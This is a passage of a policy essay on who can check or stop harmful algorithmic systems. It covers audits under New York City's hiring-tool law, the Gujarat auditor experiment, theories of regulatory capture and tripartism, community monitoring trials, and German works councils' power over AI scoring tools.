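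A deployer needs no special authority to stop using its own tool. Any judge, for example, could have ignored the COMPAS score. So where a deployer was running the system, the missing authority must have been someone else's power to make an unwilling deployer stop. For economic harms, which would include Brandt's lost income, the gap was legal rather than technical in 92 per cent of these 632 cases.

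The 80 per cent is a poor measure of how often oversight fails. If a welfare office finds a fault in testing and fixes it, the case will probably never enter a catalogue of harms. Many incidents also involve deepfakes and other fabricated content, where the person running the system may want the harm to happen. Perez counted these as legal gaps by convention, which inflates the 506. The coding of reasons is also less reliable than the coding of outcomes. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 per cent. It is fairly safe to conclude that deployers seldom interrupt a harm once it is serious enough to report, but how often they prevent harm is unknown.

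### Audits that the deployer pays for

A deployer can also hire an outside auditor. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required this of employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the employer must hire an independent auditor each year to test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and how they can ask for an alternative, though the city's rules do not require it to provide one.

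The central calculation compares selection rates. If a tool passes 60 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women to the next round, the "impact ratio" for women is 42 divided by 60, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

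In an early check, described in *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that believes its recruiters make the decisions can conclude that it doesn't have to publish anything. Outsiders cannot tell such an employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

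New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to enforce the city's law on hiring software, but it mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". State auditors rang the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. According to DLA Piper, the department also had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. A rejected candidate who complained to the city about the software would therefore probably have achieved nothing, even though the law allowed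 penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and its position has since improved. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that the city's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. More staff should help the department find missing and defective audits, but each employer will still choose and pay its own auditor, and an auditor who reports embarrassing results may not get next year's contract.

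### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether this matters comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a study done with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to commission an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards were strong on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

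The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and ran through the audits of 2009 and 2010. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (then about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the work with a small profit.
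- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically within a fortnight.
- In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also re-measured some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59 per cent were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile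 plant, so many auditors had presumably not taken all the measurements.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants the researchers had assigned it to than at plants that had hired it. The fall was therefore not due to better auditors joining.

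The plants then reduced their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was slightly over. Honest reports therefore gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to cut back. By a tentative estimate, the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

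The lesson for paying auditors is that the audited organisation should control neither the choice of auditor nor the fee. The experiment can't show which matters more, because the researchers introduced the changes together. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because plants that could still choose their auditor would look for a lenient one even if the money came from a pool, and an auditor whose measurements nobody repeated could take both the higher fee and a bribe. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, since reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new system just when the bonus began. The experiment didn't test a compulsory levy on plants, because the money came from funds raised for the study. We can only infer that a levy deployers could not withhold from a critical auditor would work in much the same way.

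It is less clear how far the result applies to AI. Duflo and colleagues believe every market for third-party audits has the same conflict of interest, but warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The conflict is present under Local Law 144, but the remedy may be harder to transfer because it depended on repeat measurements. Two teams with the same equipment should find similar amounts of dust in the same chimney ten days apart, but two honest auditors of a hiring tool could report different impact ratios because one used this year's applicants and the other used three years' worth, or because they treated missing data on race differently. To re-check such an audit, an agency would need the employer's data and fixed rules for these choices. Gujarat also had legal limits and a regulator that punished the worst offenders. New York sets no limit on the impact ratio, and until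 recently its regulator overlooked most of the problems in front of it.

Gujarat's auditors became more honest without help from the people who lived next to the plants. This counts against the idea that an audit can be independent only if affected people take part, and a city could copy the reform for hiring tools without giving applicants any new powers. But in Gujarat the pollutants and their limits were already fixed, and the auditors only had to measure the pollution truthfully. Under Local Law 144, a randomly assigned and well-paid auditor would still test only for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The auditor could report every figure correctly and still miss that the software marked people down for a gap in employment or a disability.

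## How are overseers captured, and does giving power to affected people prevent it?

Gujarat's auditors misreported pollution while the plants they inspected chose and paid them. Public regulators can also come to serve the interests of those they oversee, and so could a board of Wexmoor's welfare applicants. If the welfare office could win over such a board as easily as a plant wins over its auditor, the applicants' new powers would do them little good.

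### Stigler's theory

The best-known theory of capture comes from Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Many economists had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public.

Stigler's explanation depends on who has a reason to take part in politics. American oil companies had obtained import limits that raised the country's fuel bill by at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 for each of some 200 million people, too little for most voters to study the subject or switch parties over it. The companies had billions at stake, so they had reason to offer politicians the two things he said a party needs, votes and resources.

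Stigler looked for evidence in the details of rules. In the early 1930s, when lorries were taking freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station. If it served two or more, and so competed with the trains, the limit was 7,000. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He thought it was useless to preach to such regulators, and that people who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and stop rewarding commissioners for serving the industry.

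In Wexmoor, Larkfield Systems could lose a contract, while each taxpayer has only a few pence at stake. Unlike Stigler's motorists, each flagged applicant loses a lot. But the applicants are scattered and short of money, and most don't know one another, so they would struggle to match Larkfield's influence. An organisation with a budget and formal powers might correct this imbalance.

Stigler's "as a rule" was too strong. Fifty years later, the online magazine ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. His own statistical results were mixed. He predicted that American states would license an occupation earlier if it was larger and more concentrated in cities, and tested this for 11 occupations. Only nine of the 22 coefficients were statistically significant, though all nine were in the direction he predicted.

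### What would prove capture

Stigler also inferred the purpose of a rule from its effects: if an industry gained, it had probably wanted the rule and got it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that every regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They ask for three things before anyone claims that an industry has captured a regulator:

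1. an account of the public interest, specific enough that critics could show it to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. action by the industry, intended to bring about the shift and effective enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

Much of the famous evidence fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision but did almost no supervising, and that with age it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one interested observer expected.

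The test may be too strict. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls it "exceptionally demanding" because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to passing, but even there they find the proof of the industry's role incomplete. They accept that their test may miss some real cases, but believe false diagnoses are now much more common.

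If Wexmoor's advisory board approved all 12 of the welfare office's proposals, it could have been captured, or the proposals could have been good. Suppose instead that the board had resolved to oppose any threshold that made more than 2,000 people wait, the office then replaced three critical members, and the new board accepted a threshold that made 3,000 wait. This would meet the second and third conditions, though people could still dispute the first by arguing that 2,000 was the wrong limit. A city doesn't need such proof before it protects the board, just as a company doesn't need to catch someone stealing before it has different people approve and make payments.

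Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public still gains from the regulation, though less than it should, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime. In the book's conclusion, they suggest that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. So a board that gives the office the benefit of the doubt too often may still be worth having. But a weak overseer could be worse than none if, as Olney's letter describes, it persuades the public that somebody is already dealing with the problem.

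### Six routes to capture

Bribery is only the crudest way to capture an overseer. A deployer has at least six routes, and most of them are legal.

| Route | How it could happen in Wexmoor | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The welfare office chooses the board's members and drops the critical ones | Compare members' votes with who gets reappointed |
| Money | The office pays the board's staff and sets its budget | Check whether funding falls after critical findings |
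| Information | The board sees only figures that the office has prepared | Have an outsider recalculate a sample from the original records |
| Agenda | The board may discuss the wording of letters but not the threshold | List the decisions that the office took without the board |
| Social closeness | Members see the managers every month and rarely meet a flagged applicant | Ask people who have never met the managers to judge the same cases |
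| Abolition | The city dissolves the board, or narrows its remit, after a critical report | Compare the dates of critical reports and of changes to the board's powers |

Those who are overseen can influence who oversees them without a formal right to appoint anyone. Carpenter and Moss mention banks that choose their legal form to get the most lenient regulator. Those who are overseen can also reward an overseer later, without paying at the time. Stigler suspected that so many American politicians were lawyers because everyone employs lawyers, so an industry could reward a legislator by sending work to his firm. An overseer who hopes for a job at Larkfield has a similar reason to be agreeable.

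Information is probably the most important route to capture for AI systems, because outsiders can see hardly anything about a scoring tool. Pollution is easier to observe, since an inspector can at least see smoke, but Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, still doubt that environmental agencies often know how much pollution results from their decisions. They add that firms can deliberately complicate matters or hide evidence. Control of the agenda is harder to notice, because the overseer may do careful and independent work on questions that don't matter much.

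Capture through social closeness is the hardest kind to prove, partly because such closeness resembles good working relations. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of the agency that ran the American wage and price freeze of 1971. People who made their case in person were twice as likely to get an accommodating answer as those who wrote. This held for small businesses, giant corporations and unions. The officials may have been charmed, or they may have understood the case better. Many regulators also dislike conflict. Some nursing-home inspectors told Braithwaite that they had left the industry for government because they wanted a job with fewer worries.

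Abolition works mainly as a threat, because a board that expects to lose its powers after a harsh report may write a mild one. It can also mean moving the powers elsewhere. In the 1990s and 2000s, two federal agencies in the United States ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the national banks and savings institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss cite this as an example of regulation being weakened in ways that look like capture, and they call this kind of capture "corrosive".

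### The regulator and the firm as players in a game

Keeping regulators at a distance from those they regulate would make capture easier to prevent, but Ayres, an economist and lawyer, and Braithwaite, a criminologist, explain why it also has drawbacks. Their argument, first published in *Tripartism* (1991) and repeated in *Responsive Regulation*, starts from a game devised by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a firm emits sulphur and an agency polices it.

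The firm can follow the spirit of the law, which includes cutting pollution in cheap ways that no rule mentions, or it can evade the law. The agency can be flexible, overlooking technical breaches by a firm that is trying to comply, or it can enforce every rule to the letter. The table shows how many tons of sulphur the firm removes each year and what this costs the firm.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
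|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps to the spirit of the law | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If they play only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency gets 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other does. So the firm evades, the agency is strict, and the result is 75 tons at $3 million. Both would have preferred 100 tons at $2 million, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

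Repeated dealings can give the firm a reason to cooperate. Suppose the agency plays "tit for tat": it starts out flexible, and after that it is flexible if the firm complied the year before and strict if the firm evaded. A firm that evades once saves $1 million this year. Next year the agency is strict, and the firm has to comply to regain its trust, at a cost of $4 million instead of $2 million. Evading is therefore worthwhile only if the firm values next year's money at less than half of this year's, perhaps because it doesn't expect to deal with the agency again.

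Cooperation thus depends on the two sides meeting repeatedly. Consistent with this, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found in a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies that agencies were more likely to avoid prosecutions if they dealt with few companies or a single industry, sent the same inspectors to the same firms, and hired many inspectors from the industry. But friendships also form under these conditions, and bribes are safest. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such agencies with police vice squads, which deal with the same lawbreakers for years and so are more prone to corruption than robbery detectives. An agency can prevent this by rotating its inspectors, but it then loses the cooperation as well.

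### How cooperation turns into capture

In the model, capture means that the agency starts to care about the firm's costs as well as about pollution. Scholz's figures show the danger if we suppose that each ton of sulphur removed is worth $40,000 to the public. When the firm evades, strict enforcement removes another 25 tons, worth $1 million, and costs the firm another $2 million. An agency that cares only about pollution will enforce, but one that gives a dollar of the firm's costs more than half the weight of a dollar of public benefit will let the firm off. Once the firm knows this, it can evade every year, and the public gets 50 tons removed instead of 100.

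The firm had a reason to comply only because it expected enforcement. But once it has broken the rules, letting it off looks sensible, because enforcement costs more than the pollution it prevents.

Some sympathy for the firm is useful, however. If the agency cares nothing about the firm's costs, it may let the firm invest in a cheap new process and then demand the expensive equipment in the rulebook as well. A firm that expects this won't cooperate in the first place. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore distinguish three kinds of capture by their results:

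- "Inefficient" capture replaces cooperation with evasion that the agency tolerates, so pollution removed falls from 100 tons to 50.
- "Zero-sum" capture starts from mutual hostility and also ends in tolerated evasion. The firm saves $2 million and the public loses 25 tons. This may or may not be a net loss, but it is unfair to firms that obey the law.
- "Efficient" capture turns mutual hostility into cooperation, which benefits both sides.

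With the $40,000 figure, an agency stops making excessive demands on honest firms and stops punishing cheats at the same level of sympathy. Ayres and Braithwaite hope to end the excessive demands but keep the punishment by training regulators to be ashamed both of making such demands and of letting cheats go unpunished.

### Adding a third player

Their main remedy, tripartism, adds a public interest group as a third player. The group gets access to all the information the regulator has, a place in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

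Standing changes the payoffs. If the agency tolerates evasion, the group can go to court and have the rules enforced, which moves the firm from the bottom left of the table to the bottom right. The firm now pays $3 million and would have done better to comply. To evade safely, it must win over the group as well as the agency. Suppose winning over each one costs $600,000 a year. If the firm had to capture only the agency, it would spend $600,000 to save $1 million, but capturing both would cost $1.2 million for the same saving. Each additional group with standing raises the cost of capture, and some campaigners would refuse any bribe. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that any company would be foolish enough to offer one to Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate.

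The other two powers keep the group from suing when it shouldn't. A group that cannot tell whether the firm is complying will always prefer strict enforcement, because strict enforcement removes 25 more tons in both rows of the table. It will then attack honest firms along with cheats, so firms will benefit less from being honest. With the regulator's information, the group can be as selective as the regulator. With a seat, it can object before the firm has spent money on a plan, which is cheaper for everyone than a lawsuit afterwards.

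In Wexmoor, the welfare office would take the place of the firm. Suppose a city inspectorate oversees the scoring tool under a rule that at least one in five flagged applications must contain an error. The share falls to 15 per cent, and the inspectorate, which has worked with the office for years, accepts a promise to do better. Under tripartism, a claimants' association would have the same figures, would have been present when the office made its promise, and could take the office to a tribunal if nothing improved. Nadia Brandt would not have to discover the problem or pay for the case herself.

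Ayres and Braithwaite's clearest real example is workplace safety. By 1992, most Australian states had moved towards letting elected union representatives accompany the government inspector, receive the report and pursue enforcement if the inspector did not. These representatives are affected people, but the theory does not require guardians to be affected, only that they be the group best able to contest a decision. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest, for example, that car rental firms might be good guardians of a law on car quality. By that standard, a well-funded civil liberties organisation might oversee Wexmoor's tool better than the applicants could.

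### Who guards the group?

The group might abuse its powers or neglect them. For instance, it might prefer dramatic lawsuits to quiet improvements because lawsuits attract members and donations. Scholz found that American states in which workers complained more to the safety regulator had less effective enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that poor enforcement may have caused the complaints, and that groups tend to seek symbolic victories when they have no chance of real ones. Their reply is plausible, but they offer little evidence that power makes groups more reasonable, beyond the examples of large trade union federations in Australia and Sweden.

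They think weakness is the more common problem. They cite Joseph Rees's study of a programme in which joint committees of workers and managers took over much of the safety inspection of their own workplaces. The committees usually agreed on a solution within minutes, often one that no regulation required. But the managers were still the workers' bosses, and in serious disputes they would concede only what the workers could prove the rules required. Some simply announced the decision.

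The group can also be captured. Another body could watch it, but that body would need watching too, and so on without end. Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose keeping the role open to rivals, an idea they borrow from the economics of "contestable" markets, in which even a monopolist keeps prices low if a competitor could easily enter. Other groups should be able to compete for the role, and other candidates should be able to challenge the group's leaders. For this to work, all members must be able to see the information their representatives see, and the state should withdraw the role from groups that are undemocratic or losing support.

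Most of the time, only a few people need to pay attention. One of the two authors had headed the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which placed representatives on many government committees. Hardly any consumers read the representatives' reports, but former representatives and members of the executive read enough of them to occasionally remove a representative.

The comparison with markets is only partly reassuring. *Tripartism* acknowledges that few modern markets are contestable, and that studies of American airlines, a favourite example, did not support the theory. Somebody also has to choose the group, and if Wexmoor's council does, it regains the power of appointment, the first route to capture. *Tripartism* discusses two alternatives. Parties could state in their election programmes which groups they would recognise, or every citizen could receive a voucher to give to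 a group, and the state could recognise the group that collected the most. Wexmoor could give a voucher to each of the 10,000 applicants, because the office knows who they are. But an unknown association would probably attract few vouchers, and an established one could keep its seat for years through its name alone.

*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's book, argues that interest groups exert influence in many subtle ways that the book underestimates, so giving them regulatory powers is unlikely to serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite call their own case "purely theoretical" and ask others to find out where it holds.

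### Village roads in Indonesia

No experiment has tested tripartism as a whole, but several have compared monitoring from above with monitoring by the people affected. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Independent engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken compared this with what the village reported spending. The difference, which he called missing expenditure, measures theft without relying on anyone's opinion.

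Normally, government auditors checked about 4 per cent of such projects. In randomly chosen villages, Olken raised the chance of an audit to 100 per cent, and missing expenditure fell by eight percentage points. In other villages he tried to increase participation. Some residents received invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some also received forms for anonymous comments. On average, this made little difference.

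Olken found that participation reduced missing wages but not missing materials, which made up three quarters of the spending. A villager who isn't paid for a day's digging loses his own money, so he has good reason to speak up. When gravel goes missing, the whole village gets a slightly worse road, and each resident would prefer that somebody else confront the village head, which economists call free-riding.

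According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, the forms reduced corruption only when schools handed them out, bypassing local officials. This looks like capture on a small scale, because participation had no effect on corruption when the officials under scrutiny controlled who took part.

### Health centres in Uganda

An experiment covering 50 rural health centres in Uganda, which Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson reported in 2009, had much more encouraging results. Local organisations told residents how their centre was performing, held two rounds of village meetings, and encouraged people to hold the staff to account. A year later, residents were monitoring the centres more closely, staff seemed to be working harder, and more people were using the centres. Fewer young children had died, and children weighed more.

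*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports a larger trial of a programme closely modelled on this one, covering 376 health centres and 14,609 households in 16 districts from 2014 to 2017. An earlier version of the study, *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019), found modest improvements in treatment and patient satisfaction, but no improvement in child mortality or other health outcomes. Innovations for Poverty Action, the research organisation where Parkerson worked, also reported no evidence that residents monitored the centres more closely or put more pressure on staff.

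So the programme seems to have failed at the first step, because the people it informed about poor service did not act on it any more than others did. The small improvement in treatment may have come from staff, who knew that somebody was now collecting figures on them. Raffler and colleagues also stress that initial health conditions matter, and these vary between countries and over time. A campaign can save more lives where more children are dying of easily treated illnesses, so the same programme may achieve less as a country becomes healthier. Chance could also have contributed, since a trial with 50 centres is more likely than one with 376 to produce an unusually large effect.

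### What the experiments imply for AI

The Indonesian result on wages and materials has a close parallel in Wexmoor. When the office counts one of Brandt's moves twice, she loses her own money, as the unpaid labourer did, and has a strong motive to complain. The tool's bias against people who move often is more like the missing gravel. It harms hundreds of applicants, but none of them would gain enough from correcting it to justify months of work on the office's records. If the parallel holds, inviting applicants to meetings will help correct individual errors but do little about the tool's general faults, unless the city pays somebody to pursue them.

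Participation may be even harder with AI than with roads. Villagers could see that the road was thin, but applicants cannot see one another's scores. Villagers also live together long enough to learn whom to trust, while the group of applicants keeps changing.

However, the experiments gave people much weaker powers than tripartism would. Villagers in Indonesia received invitations and comment forms, and residents in Uganda received information and meetings. Neither group got the regulator's standing to sue, or a paid lawyer to sue for them. Ayres and Braithwaite would have expected poor results, since they warn that tripartism will not work where the weaker party has no power base and no information. Giving claimants a summary of a tool's performance is therefore a poor test of what they would do with enforceable rights, though the Ugandan trial suggests they might not use those rights.

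Olken's successful audits also relied on conditions that many AI systems lack. The auditors worked for the government, not for the village, and they could compare the accounts with the road itself. Where no such auditor exists, or where the deployer has already captured the auditor, affected people may be the only ones with a reason to demand an audit. If a claimants' association could require an independent audit of Wexmoor's tool, read the full results and take them to a tribunal, specialists would still do the measuring, but the office could no longer hide a bad result by winning over the auditor alone.

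## Can workers block an AI system through codetermination?

Wexmoor's welfare applicants have no association that could read the office's figures and take the office to a tribunal, but employees in Germany can elect something close to one. Any establishment with at least five permanent employees can have a works council, which the employees choose. The employer must inform the council, pay its costs and, on certain subjects, reach agreement with it before acting. These subjects include technology that can monitor staff, so a council can block many AI systems, at least for a while.

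### From the first plan to the expert's report

A hypothetical call centre in Leipzig has 300 employees and a works council of nine. Management wants to buy a tool that gives every agent a weekly score from 0 to 100, based on the length of calls, the share of callers who ring again about the same problem, and how closely the agent follows a script. Each month, the 30 agents with the lowest scores would lose their bonus. One agent, Deniz Aydin, takes most of the calls from a health insurer's older customers, who need more time. She knows the tool could mark her down for these longer calls, a fault that management may not have noticed.

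Section 90 of the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to inform the council in due time of planned working procedures, "including the use of artificial intelligence" in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English version, and to hand over the relevant documents. The two sides must then discuss the effects on staff early enough for the council's objections to influence the plan. These duties only require consultation, so management may listen to Aydin's point about older callers and ignore it. But section 80 also lets the council see any documents it needs for its work at any time, which is more than most people affected by an AI system can demand from its deployer.

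Nine call centre employees may not be able to tell from the documents whether the score measures anything useful. German councils could always ask for an expert, but they had to show that they needed one. Since a reform in 2021, the law presumes the need whenever a council has to assess AI, and the employer pays. The council and the employer must still agree on the expert and the cost, among other details. An employer that dislikes the council's candidate can delay the appointment for some weeks by disputing the fee, but it cannot impose its own consultant.

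### Agreement, conciliation and injunction

The council's real power comes from section 87(1) no. 6, which gives it codetermination over technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Courts read "designed" broadly. According to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, a device only has to be objectively suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. On this basis courts have upheld codetermination over an Outlook calendar and an Excel spreadsheet. A tool that scores each agent every week clearly falls under the rule. The council could also rely on its rights over performance-related pay, because the score affects the bonus, and on section 94, which requires its approval for general criteria for assessing staff.

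Management therefore needs a works agreement, a written contract with the council that binds the employer and protects every employee directly. The council might accept the tool if managers see scores only for teams of ten or more, calls from the health insurer don't count, and nobody loses a bonus because of a score. Aydin could not waive these protections without the council's consent, even if her manager pressured her to.

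If the two sides cannot agree, either may call in a conciliation committee, which works as follows:

1. Each side appoints the same number of members, say three, and they look for a neutral chair whom both accept. If they find none, the labour court appoints one.
2. The committee hears both sides and votes, at first without the chair.
3. If the vote is tied at three to three, the members discuss the matter again and the chair votes too.
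4. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement. Either side then has two weeks to ask the labour court to overturn it for exceeding the committee's powers.

Neither side can avoid a decision by staying away, because the chair and the members who attend can then decide without it. The employer pays for the whole procedure but cannot choose the chair alone, whereas Gujarat's factories both chose and paid their auditors. A chair who favoured employers would soon stop being acceptable to councils.

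The law firm Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide for employers, warns that if an employer goes ahead without completing codetermination, the works council can ask a labour court for a preliminary injunction to prevent the launch or suspend a system already in use. For some matters, the courts may also treat the employer's measures as legally ineffective, so that employees would not have had to follow instructions based on the system. An injunction lasts only until the employer has gone through codetermination, and it cannot settle whether the tool is any good.

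### A veto that somebody else can lift

The council has a suspensive veto, meaning the tool stays off until the council consents or the committee decides. The committee may approve the tool even if all nine council members object. Covington describes the committee as deciding both whether an AI tool may be deployed and on what conditions, so it could also refuse the tool altogether. But by law, the committee must weigh the interests of the business against those of the employees, and a complete ban would be hard to justify if milder conditions protected the staff. This arrangement is close to the kind of check that Pettit's argument about domination supports.

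Much of the council's bargaining power comes from delay. Suppose the call centre expects the tool to save €30,000 a month, and the committee would take six months to settle a dispute. Waiting would cost €180,000. If showing scores only for teams reduced the saving by €4,000 a month, that condition would cost €144,000 over three years. Management would do better to accept the condition at once, even if it was sure of winning before the committee. If the tool saved only €5,000 a month, the same delay would cost €30,000, and management might prefer to go to the committee. So a council has most influence over the systems that employers want most urgently. Employers complain about delay because it gives the council the same influence whether or not its objection is good.

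The veto is also much weaker after the tool launches. Either side can normally end a works agreement with three months' notice, but on matters where the committee can make a binding decision, the old terms apply until new ones replace them. This protects Aydin if management wants to drop the limits on the tool, but if the council discovers after a year that the scores are worthless, the employer can keep using the tool under the old terms while they negotiate. A careful council would therefore set an expiry date for its consent to the tool itself, like the sunset clauses Mushkani proposes for cities.

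### What the veto does not cover

Codetermination depends on what a system can do to employees, and some uses of AI fall outside it. Keßenich's *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils when Employees use AI Systems* describes the first German case on the subject, which the Hamburg Labour Court decided in January 2024. An employer had allowed staff to use ChatGPT voluntarily through their private accounts in a browser. The works council said this violated its rights. The court disagreed because the employer could not see the data that the AI company collected and so could not use them to monitor anyone.

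This is a sensible reading of a rule about surveillance, but it leaves out other effects. If half the agents began to draft their replies with a chatbot, managers might come to expect everyone to reply as quickly, even with no monitoring device installed. But employers have reasons not to rely on the ruling. Keßenich advises them to allow only company accounts, since staff might paste confidential information into private ones. Company accounts are much more likely to give the employer access to usage records, in which case the council's rights apply.

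A council also has no enforceable say over data protection as such. Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* (2025) reports that in December 2024 the Regional Labour Court of Hesse upheld a conciliation committee's decision about a new personnel system. The committee had set conditions for using log data to monitor staff, but had not written full data protection rules. The council objected, particularly to the processing of employees' data in the United States. The court held that statutes already govern data protection, so the committee had no power to rule on it. The council may still ask for information and check whether the employer obeys the law, and the two sides can agree on details voluntarily. Other regional courts may take a different view. If they follow Hesse, Leipzig's council could insist that managers never see individual scores, but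 could not insist that the recordings stay in Europe.

More fundamentally, a council answers to employees. The older people who ring the health insurer are subject to the tool in a way, because agents who lose money over long calls will hurry them, but they can't vote for the council. Job applicants can't either, though they get some indirect protection from Section 95, which requires the council's approval for guidelines on whom to recruit, move or dismiss, including guidelines that the employer draws up with AI. In establishments with more than 500 employees, the council can also demand such guidelines. A council might use this power to stop screening software from marking people down for gaps in employment. But current employees elect its members, who may prefer to use their bargaining power to get bonuses.

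Most workplaces have no council. *Arbeitgeber*, an article in the regional newspaper Ostfriesen-Zeitung about employers' reform demands, cites a study by the German Economic Institute, which is close to employers. The study found that only 7 per cent of establishments had a council. These were mainly large ones, so councils still represented one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996. Employees can usually set up a council if they want one, and in many small firms they may see no need. But without a council, nobody in the firm can use section 87 to stop a scoring tool.

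### The couriers of Kiel

Founding a works council has become harder for workers managed largely through an app. The law lets employees elect a council for an "establishment", a unit with its own management. Food couriers may work in a city where their employer has no office, and receive their shifts and messages by phone. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* (2025) describes rulings by three regional courts that such a delivery area is not an establishment, because instructions from an app do not replace human managers.

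Germany's highest labour court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, issued three decisions on 28 January 2026 that Eurofound (2026), an EU research agency, calls landmarks. One of them, *7 ABR 26/24* (2026), concerned Lieferando's couriers in Kiel, who had elected a works council in March 2023. Staff at a hub in Hamburg approved the couriers' leave, revised their shifts, and decided on warnings and dismissals. The councils in both cities argued that the old idea of an establishment no longer suited digital work, and that a group of workers with shared interests and a shared task should count as one. The court refused to recognise Kiel as an establishment or as an independent part of one.

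Press reports and statements made the result sound simpler than it was. Heise online's *Federal Labor Court* said it meant that platform workers in areas without fixed on-site management cannot elect works councils. In The Left Berlin's *More bad news for Lieferando works councils* (2026), the couriers' general works council said that the court had declared several elections invalid. In the Kiel case, however, the Bundesarbeitsgericht sent the challenge to the election back to the regional court. A Lieferando employee who was not a lawyer had filed the challenge, and the lower court had not demanded written proof that he was authorised to do so. Lieferando argued that Kiel's couriers belonged to the Hamburg unit, whose council election nobody challenged. If so, they are represented, but they share a council with couriers in a much larger city some 90 kilometres away.

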